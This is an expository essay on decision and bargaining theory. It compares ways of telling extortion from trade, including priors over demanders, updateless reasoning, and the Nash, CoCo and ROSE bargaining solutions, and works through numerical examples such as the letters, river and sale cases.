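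One reader accepted this and called it textbook extortion in a good cause. The definition's proposer thought a proportionate threat made to disarm another threat was different, though a negotiator who threatened the kidnapper's mother or his whole village would also be an extortioner. Someone then raised the case of a woman who would kick, scratch and call for help if anyone tried to snatch her handbag. A thief might wish he had dressed to look frightening enough to convince her resistance was useless. The definition would then count her as extorting good behaviour from every stranger she passes.

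The same reader compared her with a child who throws a tantrum in a shop until a parent buys a toy. The child won't bother if the parent is known never to give in, and a thief who is known never to give up may likewise meet no resistance. The reader was willing to call the child an extortionist but not the woman. The child threatens trouble to get something it had no right to, while the woman does so to keep what is hers. This distinction needs a baseline of ownership, which the definition was meant to do without.

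### Allowing only outright refusal

One way to stop hard bargaining from counting as extortion is to compare only the two policies in the table, accepting the proposal as it stands and refusing to deal at any price. A buyer who is known never to buy the object gets nothing, so paying £900 is trade. The river and fence demands are trade again, and the letters demand is still extortion. The housework, hostage and handbag cases don't change, because their targets already refuse outright.

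The restriction has two drawbacks. Without selective refusal, the test gives the same result as the non-responsive agent test in all five numerical cases. The restriction also leaves the buyer with no defence against a high price. If she is known to accept everything that the test classes as trade, the seller can ask £999 and she will pay it for a gain of £1. She needs a separate rule for what share of the surplus to insist on, and that rule depends on some account of fair division.

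It is also odd to forbid an agent that chooses among policies from refusing selectively, since "pay up to £500" is as much a policy as "never pay" and may be a better one. A definition of extortion can include this restriction, but an updateless agent would have no reason to follow it when deciding how to bargain.

Finally, the result depends on where one proposal ends and another begins. In the green-car example, the maker wants an extra £10, on top of the agreed £100, to paint the car black. If the surcharge is a separate proposal, a customer who is known to refuse it gets a black car for £100, and the demand is extortion. If the proposal is a black car for £110, and refusing it means having no car, a customer who values a black car at more than £110 does better by paying, and the extra £10 is part of an ordinary sale.

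## Baselines taken from a prior over demanders

Two people can make the same demand, backed by the same threat, even though only one of them would carry out the threat against someone who never gives in. The baselines described so far class one demand as extortion and the other as trade, which doesn't help a target that can't tell the two people apart.

One response is to judge the demand from a point before the target observed it. The target starts from a prior, here a probability distribution over the demanders it might face, and works out how well it would do on average if all of them knew that it would refuse. That average is the baseline. Let P(d) be the prior probability of demander d, and let b(d) be what d does when it knows that the target will refuse. With v and r as before:

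baseline = Σ P(d) · v(b(d), r)

The demand is extortion if a target known to comply does worse on average than this baseline. The prior matters only when the target is unsure which demander it faces. If the target is certain, the sum has a single term, and the five numerical cases have the same results as under the comparison of policies.

### Making the present situation improbable

Vladimir Nesov gave an early version of the idea in a 2010 comment on his own post, *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”*. In the same discussion, he asked why the outcome without a demand should count as the default any more than one in which the Flying Spaghetti Monster hands over $1,000, since neither is real once the demand has arrived. A reader answered that a convincing commitment to refuse would have prevented the demand, but no commitment would have made the monster exist.

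Nesov then offered what he called his current guess, that you are being blackmailed when you wish that this weren't happening and the right response is the one that makes reality "as improbable as possible". He compared this to counterfactual mugging, a thought experiment in which a reliable predictor tosses a coin and asks you for $100 if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay on tails.

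In counterfactual mugging, someone who pays on tails loses $100 and gets nothing back, yet before the toss the policy of paying was worth $4,950 on average. A victim who refuses blackmail also gives something up in the actual world for the sake of one that did not happen, but the refusal makes that other world more probable, whereas paying the mugger makes it better.

In the letters case, once the demand has arrived, the target loses 10 if it refuses and 4 if it complies. But it loses nothing if no demand is made, and being known to refuse makes that more likely. If the demander wrongly expects payment one time in twenty, a known refuser loses 0.5 on average, while a known complier loses 4. In the river case, refusing doesn't make any better outcome more likely, so the demand isn't blackmail.

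A reader objected that the definition also fits the blackmailer. Someone who threatens to set off a bomb that will kill both sides also commits to a terrible act in one possible world to make that world less likely. The reader thought the definition fit many ordinary negotiations too.

Nesov replied that the objection leaves out some of the blackmailer's options. A blackmailer can also decide not to blackmail, whether or not the victim would have given in, and so controls how good the other possible worlds are, while the victim can only change how probable they are. In the letters case, a world in which the target would pay is worth 4 to a demander that makes the demand and 0 to one that doesn't. The reader asked for a toy model, but Nesov thought simple blackmail was a good enough example, and the exchange ended without a toy model.

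Nesov's reply might also deal with hard bargaining. A buyer who refuses to pay £900 makes it more likely that the seller asks £500, but she gains from that only if she then accepts, so she affects the value of the other world as well as its probability. Taken literally, though, the condition excludes almost every victim, because a woman whose letters nobody threatens to publish can still make her life better or worse. The definition would need a rule about which of the victim's choices count, and Nesov didn't give one.

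### Demanders that look alike

Suppose letters-type and river-type demanders both ask for 4 and threaten a harm of 10, and the target can't tell them apart. A share q of demanders are river-type, meaning they would do the harm anyway.

| Target's policy | Letters-type demander | River-type demander | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known to refuse | 0 | −10 | −10q |
| Known to comply | −4 | −4 | −4 |

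Refusing is better when q is below 0.4. (This is the earlier inequality with the chance of having to pay set at 1.)

This baseline classifies every demander's demand the same way, whatever the demander's type. If q is 0.3, the baseline is −3 and every demand for 4 is extortion, even from a river-type demander who is about to cause the target a loss of 10. Raising q to 0.5 lowers the baseline to −5 and makes every such demand trade, including those from letters-type demanders who would have kept quiet. Letters-type demanders therefore profit from being hard to tell from river-types. A target that could tell them apart would pay only the river-types and lose 4q on average, which is 1.2 instead of 3 when q is 0.3.

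The sale can change in the same way. Suppose that some sellers would rather give the object away than keep it, and ask £900 only because they hope someone will pay it. If their share is g, a buyer known to refuse has an expected gain of £1,000 × g, while one who pays £900 gains £100. The price is extortion once more than one seller in ten is like this.

The closest published calculation is in Macé, Clifton and Kollin's *Open-minded updatelessness*, though they use it to choose a policy rather than to classify demands. In their version of the game of chicken, a predictor moves first, and a player called Alice sees the move before making her own. A normal predictor swerves if it foresees that Alice would drive straight whichever move it made, while a "crazy" predictor always drives straight.

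If Alice never swerves, she gets 0 against a normal predictor and −10 against a crazy one. If she swerves whenever the predictor doesn't, she gets −1 against both. She should therefore swerve if the probability of a crazy predictor is above 1/10. This is the q calculation with a loss of 1 instead of 4.

A footnote to *Open-minded updatelessness* also counts predictors as crazy if they drive on by mistake or because they misjudged Alice. In the letters case, if one letters-type demander in ten wrongly expects a known refuser to pay, and publishes when no money comes, the refuser loses 1 + 9q on average. This lowers the threshold from 0.4 to 1/3.

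### A share that depends on the policy

So far q has been fixed, but demanders can decide whether to appear based on what they expect the target to do. Suppose that of 100 potential demanders, 10 are river-type and 90 are letters-type. If the target is known to refuse, only the 10 river-types do any harm, and the target loses 100 in total. All the demanders it meets are river-type, so if it estimates q from experience, it will conclude that q is 1 and that paying 4 to avoid losing 10 is a good trade. Once it starts to pay, the other 90 make demands too, and it loses 400.

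This is the main reason for judging from before the demand. The formula should use the share that a known complier would face, which is 0.1 here. A target that has always refused will never observe that share.

A reputation for paying can also enlarge the pool of demanders. With 10 of each type, q is 0.5, paying costs 80, and refusing costs 100. But if the reputation brings in another 10 people who would not otherwise have looked for letters, q falls to 1/3 and paying costs 120. To set its baseline, the target needs to predict how many people its policy would turn into demanders.

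### Whose prior counts

An updateless agent's response to one situation depends on all the situations it thinks it might have faced. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, without the bomb, mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 5. An agent that expects to meet only rocks that always cooperate will defect and get 5. But if rocks make up 10 per cent of its opponents, and the rest cooperate only with agents that would cooperate with a rock, the agent gets 1.4 on average by defecting against rocks and 3 by cooperating with everyone. It therefore cooperates even when it faces a rock.

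Unlikely possibilities can therefore affect how an agent treats an ordinary demand. *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, a forum essay from 2024, describes an agent whose prior gives a 50 per cent chance of being in Lizard World instead of on Earth. The lizards richly reward agents whose policy is to update on what they see. If the reward is large enough, an updateless agent with this prior will refuse counterfactual muggings even on Earth, where there are no lizards to reward it.

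The same thing can happen with extortion. Suppose a target gives a 1 per cent chance to a world that pays 500 to anyone whose policy is to give in to blackmail. In the letters case, complying is then worth about +1 on average and refusing is worth 0, so the demand counts as trade under this target's prior.

A milder form of the problem came up in a forum discussion, *Does UDT *really* get counter-factually mugged?*. One participant pointed out that an agent with a broad prior should pay a counterfactual mugger only because muggers are more likely to exist than anti-muggers, who would do the opposite. The case for refusing extortion likewise depends on few demanders punishing refusal for its own sake. Suppose a fraction *a* of demanders harm known refusers and leave known compliers alone, and the rest are letters-type. The expected loss is then 10*a* from refusing and 4(1 − *a*) from complying,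 so refusing is better only if *a* is below 2/7, or about 29 per cent.

Ruling out such priors as mistaken requires a standard for what makes a prior correct. The 2024 essay argues that anyone who applies updateless reasoning needs one, and that accuracy alone can't provide it. A coin lands one way or the other, so calling it fair describes somebody's uncertainty about it. The share of river-type demanders is at least a fact about a population, but in an acausal case the target has never observed any of its members.

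*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), which concerns AI agents that produce disastrous outcomes, distinguishes the prior an agent acts on from the prior used to evaluate its policy. A prior that a designer gives an agent is part of the agent, so it makes little sense to evaluate the agent's policy by it. The evaluation should use the beliefs of the designer or a third party.

In extortion cases, this gives two baselines, one from the target's prior and one from an observer's. If the target believes q is 0.6 and the observer believes it is 0.1, the target thinks it is making a sensible trade when it pays, while the observer thinks the target is being extorted. The observer's prior seems better for classifying the demand, but the target can only act on its own prior.

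### Possibilities the target had not considered

A target's prior may also omit a type of demander because the target never thought of it. Macé and colleagues call an agent open-minded if, when it becomes aware of a new possibility, it adopts the prior it should have had from the start and follows the policy that is best under that prior. A closed-minded agent keeps its old plan.

Suppose the target has only ever considered letters-type demanders, so its baseline is 0 and it refuses. It then realises that river-types could exist. If it gives equal probability to every type it can think of, q becomes 0.5, the baseline drops to −5, and the demand it was refusing becomes trade, even though the demander hasn't changed. A letters-type demander would therefore gain by pointing out to the target that river-types could exist. In the game of chicken, a normal predictor can exploit an open-minded Alice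 in the same way. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always both follow the best policy by its revised prior and avoid such exploitation, and they prefer following the policy.

They leave open how to set the revised prior. One popular rule keeps the probabilities of the old possibilities in the same ratio to each other, but it doesn't determine the probability of the new one. For a target that has just thought of river-type demanders, that probability is q.

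*Geometric UDT*, a 2025 post, derives an agent's prior from a bargain. It grew out of a problem in which an AI doesn't know whether people value puppies or rainbows. Under certain assumptions, an updateless AI would produce only rainbows, because they take fewer resources to make, even after learning that people want puppies. The post treats the hypotheses in the prior as parties to a negotiation. If they fail to agree, the agent does what it would have done by updating on the evidence. Otherwise it chooses the policy that maximises the product of their gains over that fallback. This is equivalent to replacing the agent's honest prior with a "fair" one.

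This would do badly against blackmail. Suppose the demander is letters-type under one hypothesis and river-type under another. An agent that updates on the demand pays 4 under both. Refusing instead would gain 4 under the first hypothesis but lose 6 under the second. Refusing only some of the time would also do worse than paying under the second. No policy improves on the fallback under both, so the target always pays, even if it thinks that only one demander in a thousand is river-type. The 2024 essay notes a similar difficulty with counterfactual mugging, where the branch that pays gets nothing in return, and suggests that the sacrifice might be part of a larger bargain covering many problems.

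### When the two agents have different priors

The demander has to predict the target's decision, so it needs to know the target's prior. Suppose the target believes q is 0.3 and therefore refuses. A letters-type demander thinks the target believes q is 0.5, so it expects to be paid and adopts the policy of publishing unless it gets 4. The target refuses, and they end up with −1 and −10, even though both followed the best policy given their own beliefs.

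If both agents are updateless, neither lets its policy depend on what the other demands. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* argues that they are then back in a game of chicken with simultaneous moves, and that nothing guarantees they have the same prior. It adds that, in bargaining generally, a method is only effective against some particular distribution of opponents, and agents with different histories may have met different opponents. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* compares the difficulty to a disagreement about fairness, and finds no convincing argument that even superintelligent agents would arrive at beliefs that let them coordinate.

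Formal work mostly avoids the problem by giving everyone the same prior. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, studies agents in parts of the universe that can't affect each other. Each agent treats its own choice to cooperate as evidence that similar agents elsewhere will cooperate. Treutlein assumes a common prior and leaves other cases to future work. Even with a common prior, the agents' beliefs differ once each learns its own values.

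In one of Treutlein's examples, two types of agent can spend resources on either type's goals, and the benefit grows with the square root of the amount spent. If each type thinks that others are equally likely to be of either type, cooperation gives it about 41 per cent more than it could expect otherwise. If each thinks that three quarters of the others share its own values, the gain is only about 5 per cent. Treutlein calls the effect of differing beliefs a tax on trade. Each side must believe that a proposal beats its own baseline, and fewer proposals meet this condition as the two sides' beliefs diverge.

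### How far back to go

The target must also decide how much of its knowledge to ignore. As with the comparison of policies, a demand from the demander that changed its preferences is extortion if the prior describes demanders before any such change, but can become trade if the prior describes them afterwards.

Going back further can make extortion count as trade. An agent that doesn't yet know whether it will be the demander or the target might give each role an even chance and value gains and losses the same in either. In the letters case, a world where targets pay is worth (4 − 4)/2 = 0 to this agent, because it is as likely to receive the payment as to make it. A world where targets refuse and nobody publishes is also worth 0. Complying doesn't leave the agent below the baseline, so the demand is trade. By this baseline, a demand is extortion only if complying with it wastes something,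 like the 3 that the altered demander spends on changing itself.

But some agreements benefit both sides only while they share the same uncertainty about the future, as Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) points out. Suppose a flood will hit one of two neighbours, each equally likely, and the flooded one will lose 10. The dry neighbour can give up 4 to reduce that loss by 8. Before the flood, a mutual promise to help improves each neighbour's expected result from −5 to −3. After it, the dry neighbour compares −4 with 0. If the flooded neighbour insists on the help, the demand is trade by the earlier baseline and extortion by the later one.

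The 2024 essay considers a limit on how long an agent should keep judging from its original prior. In its example, the counterfactual mugger comes back every week for another $100, citing the same coin toss each time. A strictly updateless agent pays forever, although many people would feel foolish by the hundredth week. Under a rule the essay calls "Eventual Learning", an agent may ignore a fact for a while but must eventually update on it. The essay doesn't fully endorse the rule.

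Eventual Learning would help a target with a river-type neighbour. If q is 0.1, a target without the rule refuses and loses 10 every year because of letters-type demanders it might have met but didn't. With the rule, it would at some point accept that its neighbour is river-type and start paying 4. But a letters-type demander who can repeat the harm may then find it worthwhile to hold out. If the target gives in after ten refusals, the demander loses 10 by carrying out its threat ten times, and earns that back with three years of payments.

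## Baselines computed by bargaining theory

Bargaining theory, a branch of game theory, studies how two sides divide the gains from an agreement. It compares every agreement with a disagreement point, the pair of payoffs the sides get if they don't agree. If a target could calculate this point from what each side can do and how much each side values each outcome, the target would have a baseline that doesn't depend on a shared past or a prior over demanders.

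Most uses of the theory take the disagreement point for granted. In an ordinary sale, everyone assumes that without a deal the seller keeps the goods and the buyer keeps her money. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), a paper relating game theory to machine learning, describes the disagreement point as a fallback that the designer of the agents must specify but usually leaves implicit.

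The idea of disagreement is also odd when agents never negotiate. Treutlein raises this difficulty but still models such agents as bargainers, because they have to reach the same compromise without talking. If a solution follows from a few plausible principles, each agent can expect the other to find it too.

John Nash proposed the best-known solution in 1950. Let u be the demander's payoff and v the target's, and let u₀ and v₀ be their payoffs if they disagree. Among the agreements that leave neither side worse off than disagreeing, the Nash bargaining solution is the one that maximises:

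(u − u₀)(v − v₀)

If the two sides can pay each other, and each values money in proportion to its amount, they should choose the outcome with the highest total value and split the surplus over no deal equally. In the sale, that surplus is £991, so each side gains £495.50 and the price is £504.50.

One rival to Nash's solution, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope to gain. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* compares the two solutions on a pie shared by a risk-neutral agent and one that dislikes risk. The risk-neutral agent gets two thirds under Nash's solution and about 62 per cent under Kalai–Smorodinsky. But Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, point out that once the sides can pay each other, all the major solutions give the same result. What each side gets then depends only on the disagreement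 point and the total available.

The baseline could be either the target's payoff at the disagreement point or its payoff in the solution. A price of £900 in the sale is trade by the first baseline, because the buyer still gains £100, but extortion by the second, because she could have expected to gain £495.50. The disagreement point serves the same purpose as the earlier baselines. The solution adds a rule for dividing the surplus, which a buyer who accepts everything classed as trade would otherwise lack.

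### The CoCo value

The CoCo value, short for "cooperation/competition", is a solution for games in which the players can pay each other. Kalai and Kalai derive it by splitting the payoffs of any two-player game into two parts:

u = (u + v)/2 + (u − v)/2

v = (u + v)/2 − (u − v)/2

The part they share, (u + v)/2, is a game in which both players want the same thing. The rest is a game in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The players cooperate fully in the shared game and fight as hard as they can in the other. Let w be the highest value of u − v that the demander can guarantee whatever the target does. Then:

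demander's CoCo value = ½ max(u + v) + ½ w

target's CoCo value = ½ max(u + v) − ½ w

Kalai and Kalai illustrate this with two hot-dog vendors who each choose between a beach with 200 customers and an airport with 80. The first vendor makes $3 per customer and the second makes $1. If they choose the same place, they share the customers equally. If they act independently, both go to the beach and make $300 and $100. They would make $680 in total if the second vendor went to the airport, but that vendor would get only $80 of it. The CoCo value is $440 for the first vendor and $240 for the second, so the first takes the beach and pays the second $160 to go to the airport.

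The same payoffs result if each side picks a fallback that makes its own payoff minus the other's as large as possible, and the two then split the surplus over that fallback equally. For the vendors, the fallback is for both to go to the beach, which they would have done anyway. In the letters case, it is something that the demander would not otherwise do:

1. Publishing gives the demander −1 and the target −10, a difference of 9 in the demander's favour. Keeping quiet gives a difference of 0. The demander's fallback is therefore to publish.
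2. The fallback payoffs add up to −11. If the letters stay private, the total is 0, so the surplus is 11.
3. Each side gets half the surplus, 5.5. The demander ends up with 4.5 and the target with −4.5.

The target therefore pays 4.5 for silence, which is more than the demander asked for. In the river case, the fallback is to divert the river, which gives the demander 2 and the target −10. The surplus is 8, so the demander gets 6 and the target gets −6.

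If the baseline is the disagreement point, it is −10 in both cases, and both demands for 4 count as trade. They also count as trade if the baseline is the CoCo value itself, since paying 4 is better for the target than paying 4.5 or 6.

A forum writer who posts as Diffractor explained the CoCo value in a series of posts in 2022 but argued against adopting it, because it rewards people for inventing ways to hurt each other. Suppose a player gains access to an option that it doesn't care about and that the other player would pay $1,000 to avoid. The difference in the first player's favour rises by $1,000, so it can demand $500 for not using the option.

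Economists have known about this feature since Nash (1953), in which each player chooses a threat to improve its position before bargaining starts. Kalai and Kalai (2013), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, show that, for two players who can pay each other, all the major theories with such threats lead to the same solution. Kohlberg and Neyman (2021) define a value for games with any number of players, and count the ability to make threats as part of what a player's position is worth. A theory of what a position is worth can reasonably include threats, but a target that uses it to decide which threats to refuse will end up giving in to them.

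One reader of Diffractor's posts doubted that there was a problem. The reader thought bargaining by threats repels us partly because we care about other people, which our utility functions should include anyway, and partly because we imagine that all our existing agreements have dissolved and we have to start over, which nobody wants. In the reader's view, neither reaction shows that the solution is wrong for agents that have no agreements yet.

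Treutlein gives an example without side payments in which a player does worse under Nash's theory of threats than without bargaining. Each player would get 3 if each did what was best for itself. One can threaten an act that would lower its own payoff by 1 and the other's by 6. With this threat as the disagreement point, the threatener gets 4.75 and the other player gets 2.5. Treutlein thinks rational agents should refuse to be coerced like this, and so should not measure their gains from a threatened outcome.

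Treutlein also objects that threats of this kind need a commitment that people often can't make credibly. That objection may be weaker for powerful AIs. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that they might commit themselves by deploying subagents bound to instructions that others can audit.

### An axiom that rewards threats

Kalai and Kalai show that the CoCo value is the only solution that satisfies five conditions. The players waste nothing. A player who gets more than the other in every outcome also gets more in the solution. Adding a fixed sum to a player's payoffs adds the same sum to that player's value. Adding an option equivalent to a random mixture of existing options changes nothing. A player never loses by gaining an option.

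Diffractor blames the last condition. In the letters case, the argument starts, roughly, with a demander that can't help publishing and a target with a button that would instead give the demander 4.5 and the target −4.5. The target would press it to avoid losing 10. If the demander then gains the option of keeping quiet, the last condition implies that its payoff can't fall below 4.5. Taking the target's button away changes nothing, because the two could reach the same result by agreement. So a demander that is free to keep quiet must also get 4.5.

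Diffractor answers that we might pay someone who was going to harm us through no choice of their own, but not someone who could stop. The game of chicken shows that an extra option can reasonably leave a player worse off. Any sensible opponent swerves if your car has no steering wheel, but once you have one, the opponent can expect you to swerve some of the time.

### Falling back on an equilibrium

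Diffractor's first alternative requires each side's fallback to be its best response to the other's. The disagreement point is then a Nash equilibrium, so neither side regrets its fallback if the talks fail. Under the CoCo value, by contrast, the demander in the letters case would have to publish and lose 1, when it would lose nothing by keeping quiet.

In the letters case, if there is no agreement, the demander does best to keep quiet and the target does best not to pay, so the disagreement point is (0, 0). There is no surplus to divide, and the demander gets 0. In the river case, the demander diverts the river if there is no agreement, so the disagreement point is (2, −10), and splitting the surplus again gives the demander 6.

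With the disagreement point as the baseline, the letters demand counts as extortion and the river demand as trade. In all five cases this baseline matches the one from the comparison with a non-responsive agent, because the target's only choice is whether to pay, and it never pays without an agreement. The two baselines can differ if both sides have several possible acts, because in an equilibrium the target chooses its best reply instead of having its behaviour fixed in advance.

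Diffractor prefers correlated equilibria, in which a shared random signal, such as a coin toss, assigns each player an action, and neither gains by choosing a different one. These equilibria are easier to compute, and any random mixture of two of them is also a correlated equilibrium. But the players need a signal they can both see.

The main difficulty is that many games have more than one equilibrium. Suppose that in chicken, a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 1, and the one who swerves gets −1. Both get 0 if both swerve and −10 if they crash. In one equilibrium the first driver goes straight and the second swerves, and in another they switch roles. The payoffs in each add up to 0, the highest possible total, so neither leaves a surplus to bargain over. Choosing either one as the fallback therefore decides who wins. A coin toss between the two is a fairer fallback,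 but the definition of an equilibrium gives no reason to choose it.

This problem is less serious for agents that can't affect each other. Treutlein shows that if each agent's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each agent's conduct, the equilibrium is unique apart from ties, and in it each agent does what it values most in its own surroundings. The acausal letters and river cases meet this condition. The condition fails if the value of one agent's act depends on what the other does. For example, an agent that cares about average welfare across the universe can't judge one region separately from the rest.

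With three or more agents, using an equilibrium as the fallback can leave no stable agreement, even when the equilibrium is unique. In another of Treutlein's examples, three agents get 5, 5 and 15 if they ignore one another. The first two could get 8 each by pursuing a shared goal, but the third would then get only 5. No feasible agreement gives the pair 8 each and the third 15, so if the third agent insists on at least 15, the pair will leave it out. Treutlein suggests setting an agent's fallback at the worst it could get when the others form whatever efficient partnerships they like, without threatening anyone. That would lower the third agent's baseline even though nobody has demanded anything from it.

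A commenter on Diffractor's post questioned why an updateless agent's fallback has to be a best response at all. Such an agent can choose any policy it likes, including going straight in chicken if the bargaining fails. If this policy leads to a better agreement, the bargaining doesn't fail and the agent never bears the cost. In the letters case, a demander could adopt the policy of publishing without an agreement for the same reason. (The commenter added, as a weaker argument, that an equilibrium fallback gives agents more reason to change their preferences before bargaining.)

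The target can use the same defence by adopting a policy of never paying for silence. If both agents use it, the letters become public. The objection shows that updateless agents won't necessarily use an equilibrium as their fallback, but not that they should use the CoCo fallback.

The commenter suggested using whatever actually happens when bargaining breaks down as the baseline. Any agreement that both sides prefer to that outcome would then be a real improvement for both. But successful bargainers never find out what the conflict would have been like, so the commenter proposed assuming that some negotiations fail and using the observed consequences. Neighbours may have a record of past failures, but agents that only predict each other have none and would have to predict the breakdown as well.

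### The ROSE value

An equilibrium fallback switches as abruptly as the comparison with a non-responsive agent. The target pays nothing if the demander would lose 0.01 by publishing the letters, but about 5 if the demander would gain 0.01. Diffractor considered this a serious flaw and looked for a solution that changes smoothly and is also unaffected by threats.

The result is the ROSE value, short for "random-order surplus extraction". Its definition is simplest when one side can act and the other can only pay, as in the five cases. Let max u be the most that the demander can get from its own acts, before any payment. Then:

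demander's ROSE value = max u

target's ROSE value = max(u + v) − max u

The target pays just enough to make the demander as well off as if it had acted selfishly, plus a token amount such as a cent, and keeps the rest of the surplus. In the letters case, the demander does best by keeping quiet, so both get 0. In the river case, the demander could get 2 by diverting the river, and the two payoffs can total at most 0, so the demander gets 2 and the target gets −2. If publishing the letters gained the demander 0.01, the price would be 0.01.

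For games of this type, Diffractor proves that no other solution meets five conditions:

- Each side gets at least what it can guarantee by itself.
- The two sides waste nothing.
- Duplicate options make no difference.
- The side that acts never loses by having more options.
- Giving the players costless ways to destroy each other's utility makes no difference.

In the river case, the proof works like this:

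1. Start with a simpler game in which the demander can leave the river alone or press a button that gives it 2 and the target −2. The demander can guarantee itself 2 by pressing the button, and the target can guarantee itself −2 by never paying. The total can't exceed 0, so they get 2 and −2.
2. Let the demander also destroy any amount of its own or the target's utility. By the last condition, nothing changes.
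3. Let the demander divert the river. This has the same effect as pressing the button and then destroying 8 of the target's utility, so it adds nothing new.
4. Take away the button and the power to destroy. The demander can't gain by losing options, so it gets at most 2, and it can still get 2 by diverting the river. Since they waste nothing, the target gets −2.

The demander therefore receives compensation for what it gives up, but nothing for being able to do the target 8 more units of harm. This is the amount that Gauthier's rule allows. The result depends heavily on the last condition, which anyone who thinks that destructive power should count in bargaining can reject. But a target that doesn't want to give anyone a reason to acquire such power has good grounds to accept it.

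The table gives the price that each method sets, which is what the target should pay if it accepts that method's solution.

| Case | Asking price | CoCo value | Equilibrium fallback | ROSE value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 4 | 4.5 | 0 | 0 |
| River | 4 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Altered demander, after the change | 4 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Fence | 4 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Sale | £900 | £504.50 | £504.50 | £9 |

These methods, like the earlier tests based on payoffs alone, don't distinguish the river case from the fence case. If the ROSE value is the baseline, the demand for 4 in the river case is extortion, because a fair payment would have been 2.

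The £9 price in the sale looks like the outcome of the hard bargaining that caused problems for the policy test. That price depends on treating the sale as a game in which the seller can hand over the object and the buyer can only pay. If the two have to agree on a price or get nothing, the ROSE price is £504.50, halfway between their valuations, as in the other solutions. The price therefore depends on whether insisting on a price counts as one of the seller's moves.

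### When both sides can act

If both sides can act, Diffractor imagines tossing a coin for the "initiative". The side that wins it moves first and assumes that the other will simply do what is best for itself. It then pays the other side as little as possible to do whatever gives the highest total instead. The most it can gain in this way is its extractable surplus, which is the highest total available after its own act, minus what the other side would get by responding selfishly. If E is the extractable surplus of the demander and F that of the target, then:

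demander's ROSE value = ½ max(u + v) + ½(E − F)

The target gets the rest. The formula resembles the CoCo value, but it compares what each side could extract by paying the other, instead of what each could get in a fight. If a weapon does the same damage whatever the other side does, it lowers both terms in E equally and so has no effect.

Diffractor reports that the value is still vulnerable to conditional threats, which do damage only if the other side makes an unwelcome choice. Suppose the target owns a field, and farming it is worth 10 to the target. Letting the demander's animals graze there is worth 6 to the demander and 2 to the target.

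- With no weapons, the target would farm anyway. The demander can extract nothing, the target can extract 10, and the demander's value is 5 + ½(0 − 10) = 0.
- With a weapon that costs the target 100 whatever it does, the demander still gets 0. Its CoCo value would be 50.
- With mines that cost the target 100 only if it farms, the target's best response is to allow grazing. The total is then 8, of which the target gets 2, so the demander can extract 6. Its value is 5 + ½(6 − 10) = 3.

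In the last version, the demander lays no mines, and the target farms the field and pays 3. The target would still pay 3 if the mines would have done it 1,000 of harm, because the payment depends on what the demander gains from the grazing and not on the size of the threatened harm. Under the CoCo value, the owner of an unconditional weapon receives more if the weapon is more destructive. Under the ROSE value, an agent can still gain by making a threat, but it gains nothing extra by making the threat worse.

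If both sides developed perfect conditional threats, Diffractor expects the result to resemble tossing a coin to decide who gets their way.

Diffractor later found a proof for two acting players, similar to the one for a single acting player, but wasn't satisfied with the conditions it needed. With more players, an early version of the method could leave someone with less than they could guarantee alone. In Diffractor's example, a group of housemates live with a bomb that will go off unless someone puts a dollar in it. If the bomb counts as a player, the early version gives it less than a dollar, and the house blows up. The revised version gives every player at least what it can guarantee alone.

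### Without money or a fixed disagreement point

All the prices above assume that the demander gains exactly as much as the target gives up. Kalai and Kalai list the assumptions of side payments and risk-neutral players among the limits of their theory. No money can change hands in an acausal demand. Instead, the target does something in its own surroundings that the demander values, and the demander may gain much less from this than the target loses.

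Suppose that in the river case, each unit the target gives up is worth only half a unit to the demander. With diversion as the disagreement point, the Nash solution has the target give up 7 units, which are worth 3.5 to the demander. A demand for 4 units would get the demander 2, no better than diverting the river.

In the general case of games without payments, Diffractor treats the rate at which one side loses utility as the other gains it as the exchange rate of an imaginary currency. The solution is an outcome where, at the local exchange rate, the CoCo value includes no further payments. Diffractor found that John Harsanyi had reached the same solution in a different way in 1963. In a game with a fixed disagreement point, it is the same as the Nash solution. *A coco theory for cooperative bargaining* (2025) shows that a decomposition similar to the CoCo value's singles out the Nash solution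 among those that don't depend on each side's units of utility.

The ROSE value can be extended in the same way, but Diffractor couldn't prove that a suitable outcome always exists, and some games have several. In a bargaining game, every such outcome is at least as good for both sides as a coin toss in which the winner chooses its favourite of the results the loser wouldn't walk away from. Making disagreement worse has no effect unless it changes which results a loser would walk away from. If two people have settled on a division and then learn that failing to agree means being eaten by sharks, they can usually keep the same division.

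That limit can bring the old problem back, because the two sides can't know how much a winner could take until they know what happens when the loser refuses. In the river case, if walking away means the demander diverts the river, the target would pay up to 10. The coin toss then gives the demander either 10 or 2, an average of 6.

*Nash bargaining with a nondeterministic threat* (Soileau, 2008) uses a coin toss of this kind for problems that have no definite disagreement point. If the players don't agree, one chosen at random picks any available outcome that doesn't harm the other without benefiting the chooser. Neither player will accept less than it expects from the toss, so they discard every outcome that gives either player less than that. They then imagine a new toss over the remaining outcomes and repeat the process. The remaining set at least halves in size each time and shrinks to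 a single point. But the method starts from a bounded set of possible outcomes, and in an extortion case somebody has to decide whether that set includes the demander taking everything the target owns.

Diffractor suggests a similar procedure for choosing among several ROSE outcomes, in which the players bargain over which outcome to use, then over any remaining disagreement. Each round should leave less to disagree about, though Diffractor hasn't proved that it does. A reader asked what would stop an obstinate player from threatening to destroy everything over the last small piece. Diffractor replied that you can't stop someone from behaving this way, but you can act so that they don't gain from it.

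### The baker's costs

A reader of the ROSE post raised the case of Bob, a baker who has spent $1 on ingredients and baked some bread, which he can either give to Alice or throw away. He has no use for the bread, so his best selfish act is worth 0 and the ROSE value has Alice pay him one cent. The reader asked how an honest baker could make a profit at that price.

The reader's answer was that Bob should phone Alice before he bakes. He can still save the dollar then, so she has to offer $1.01, which she will do if she values the bread at least that much. If there is only a 50 per cent chance that she will want bread, she can pay $1.01 whether or not she wants it, or $2.02 only if she does. If she might want the bread a lot or only slightly, the payments still need to average $1.01 over the possibilities, but each possible Alice would prefer that the others paid more.

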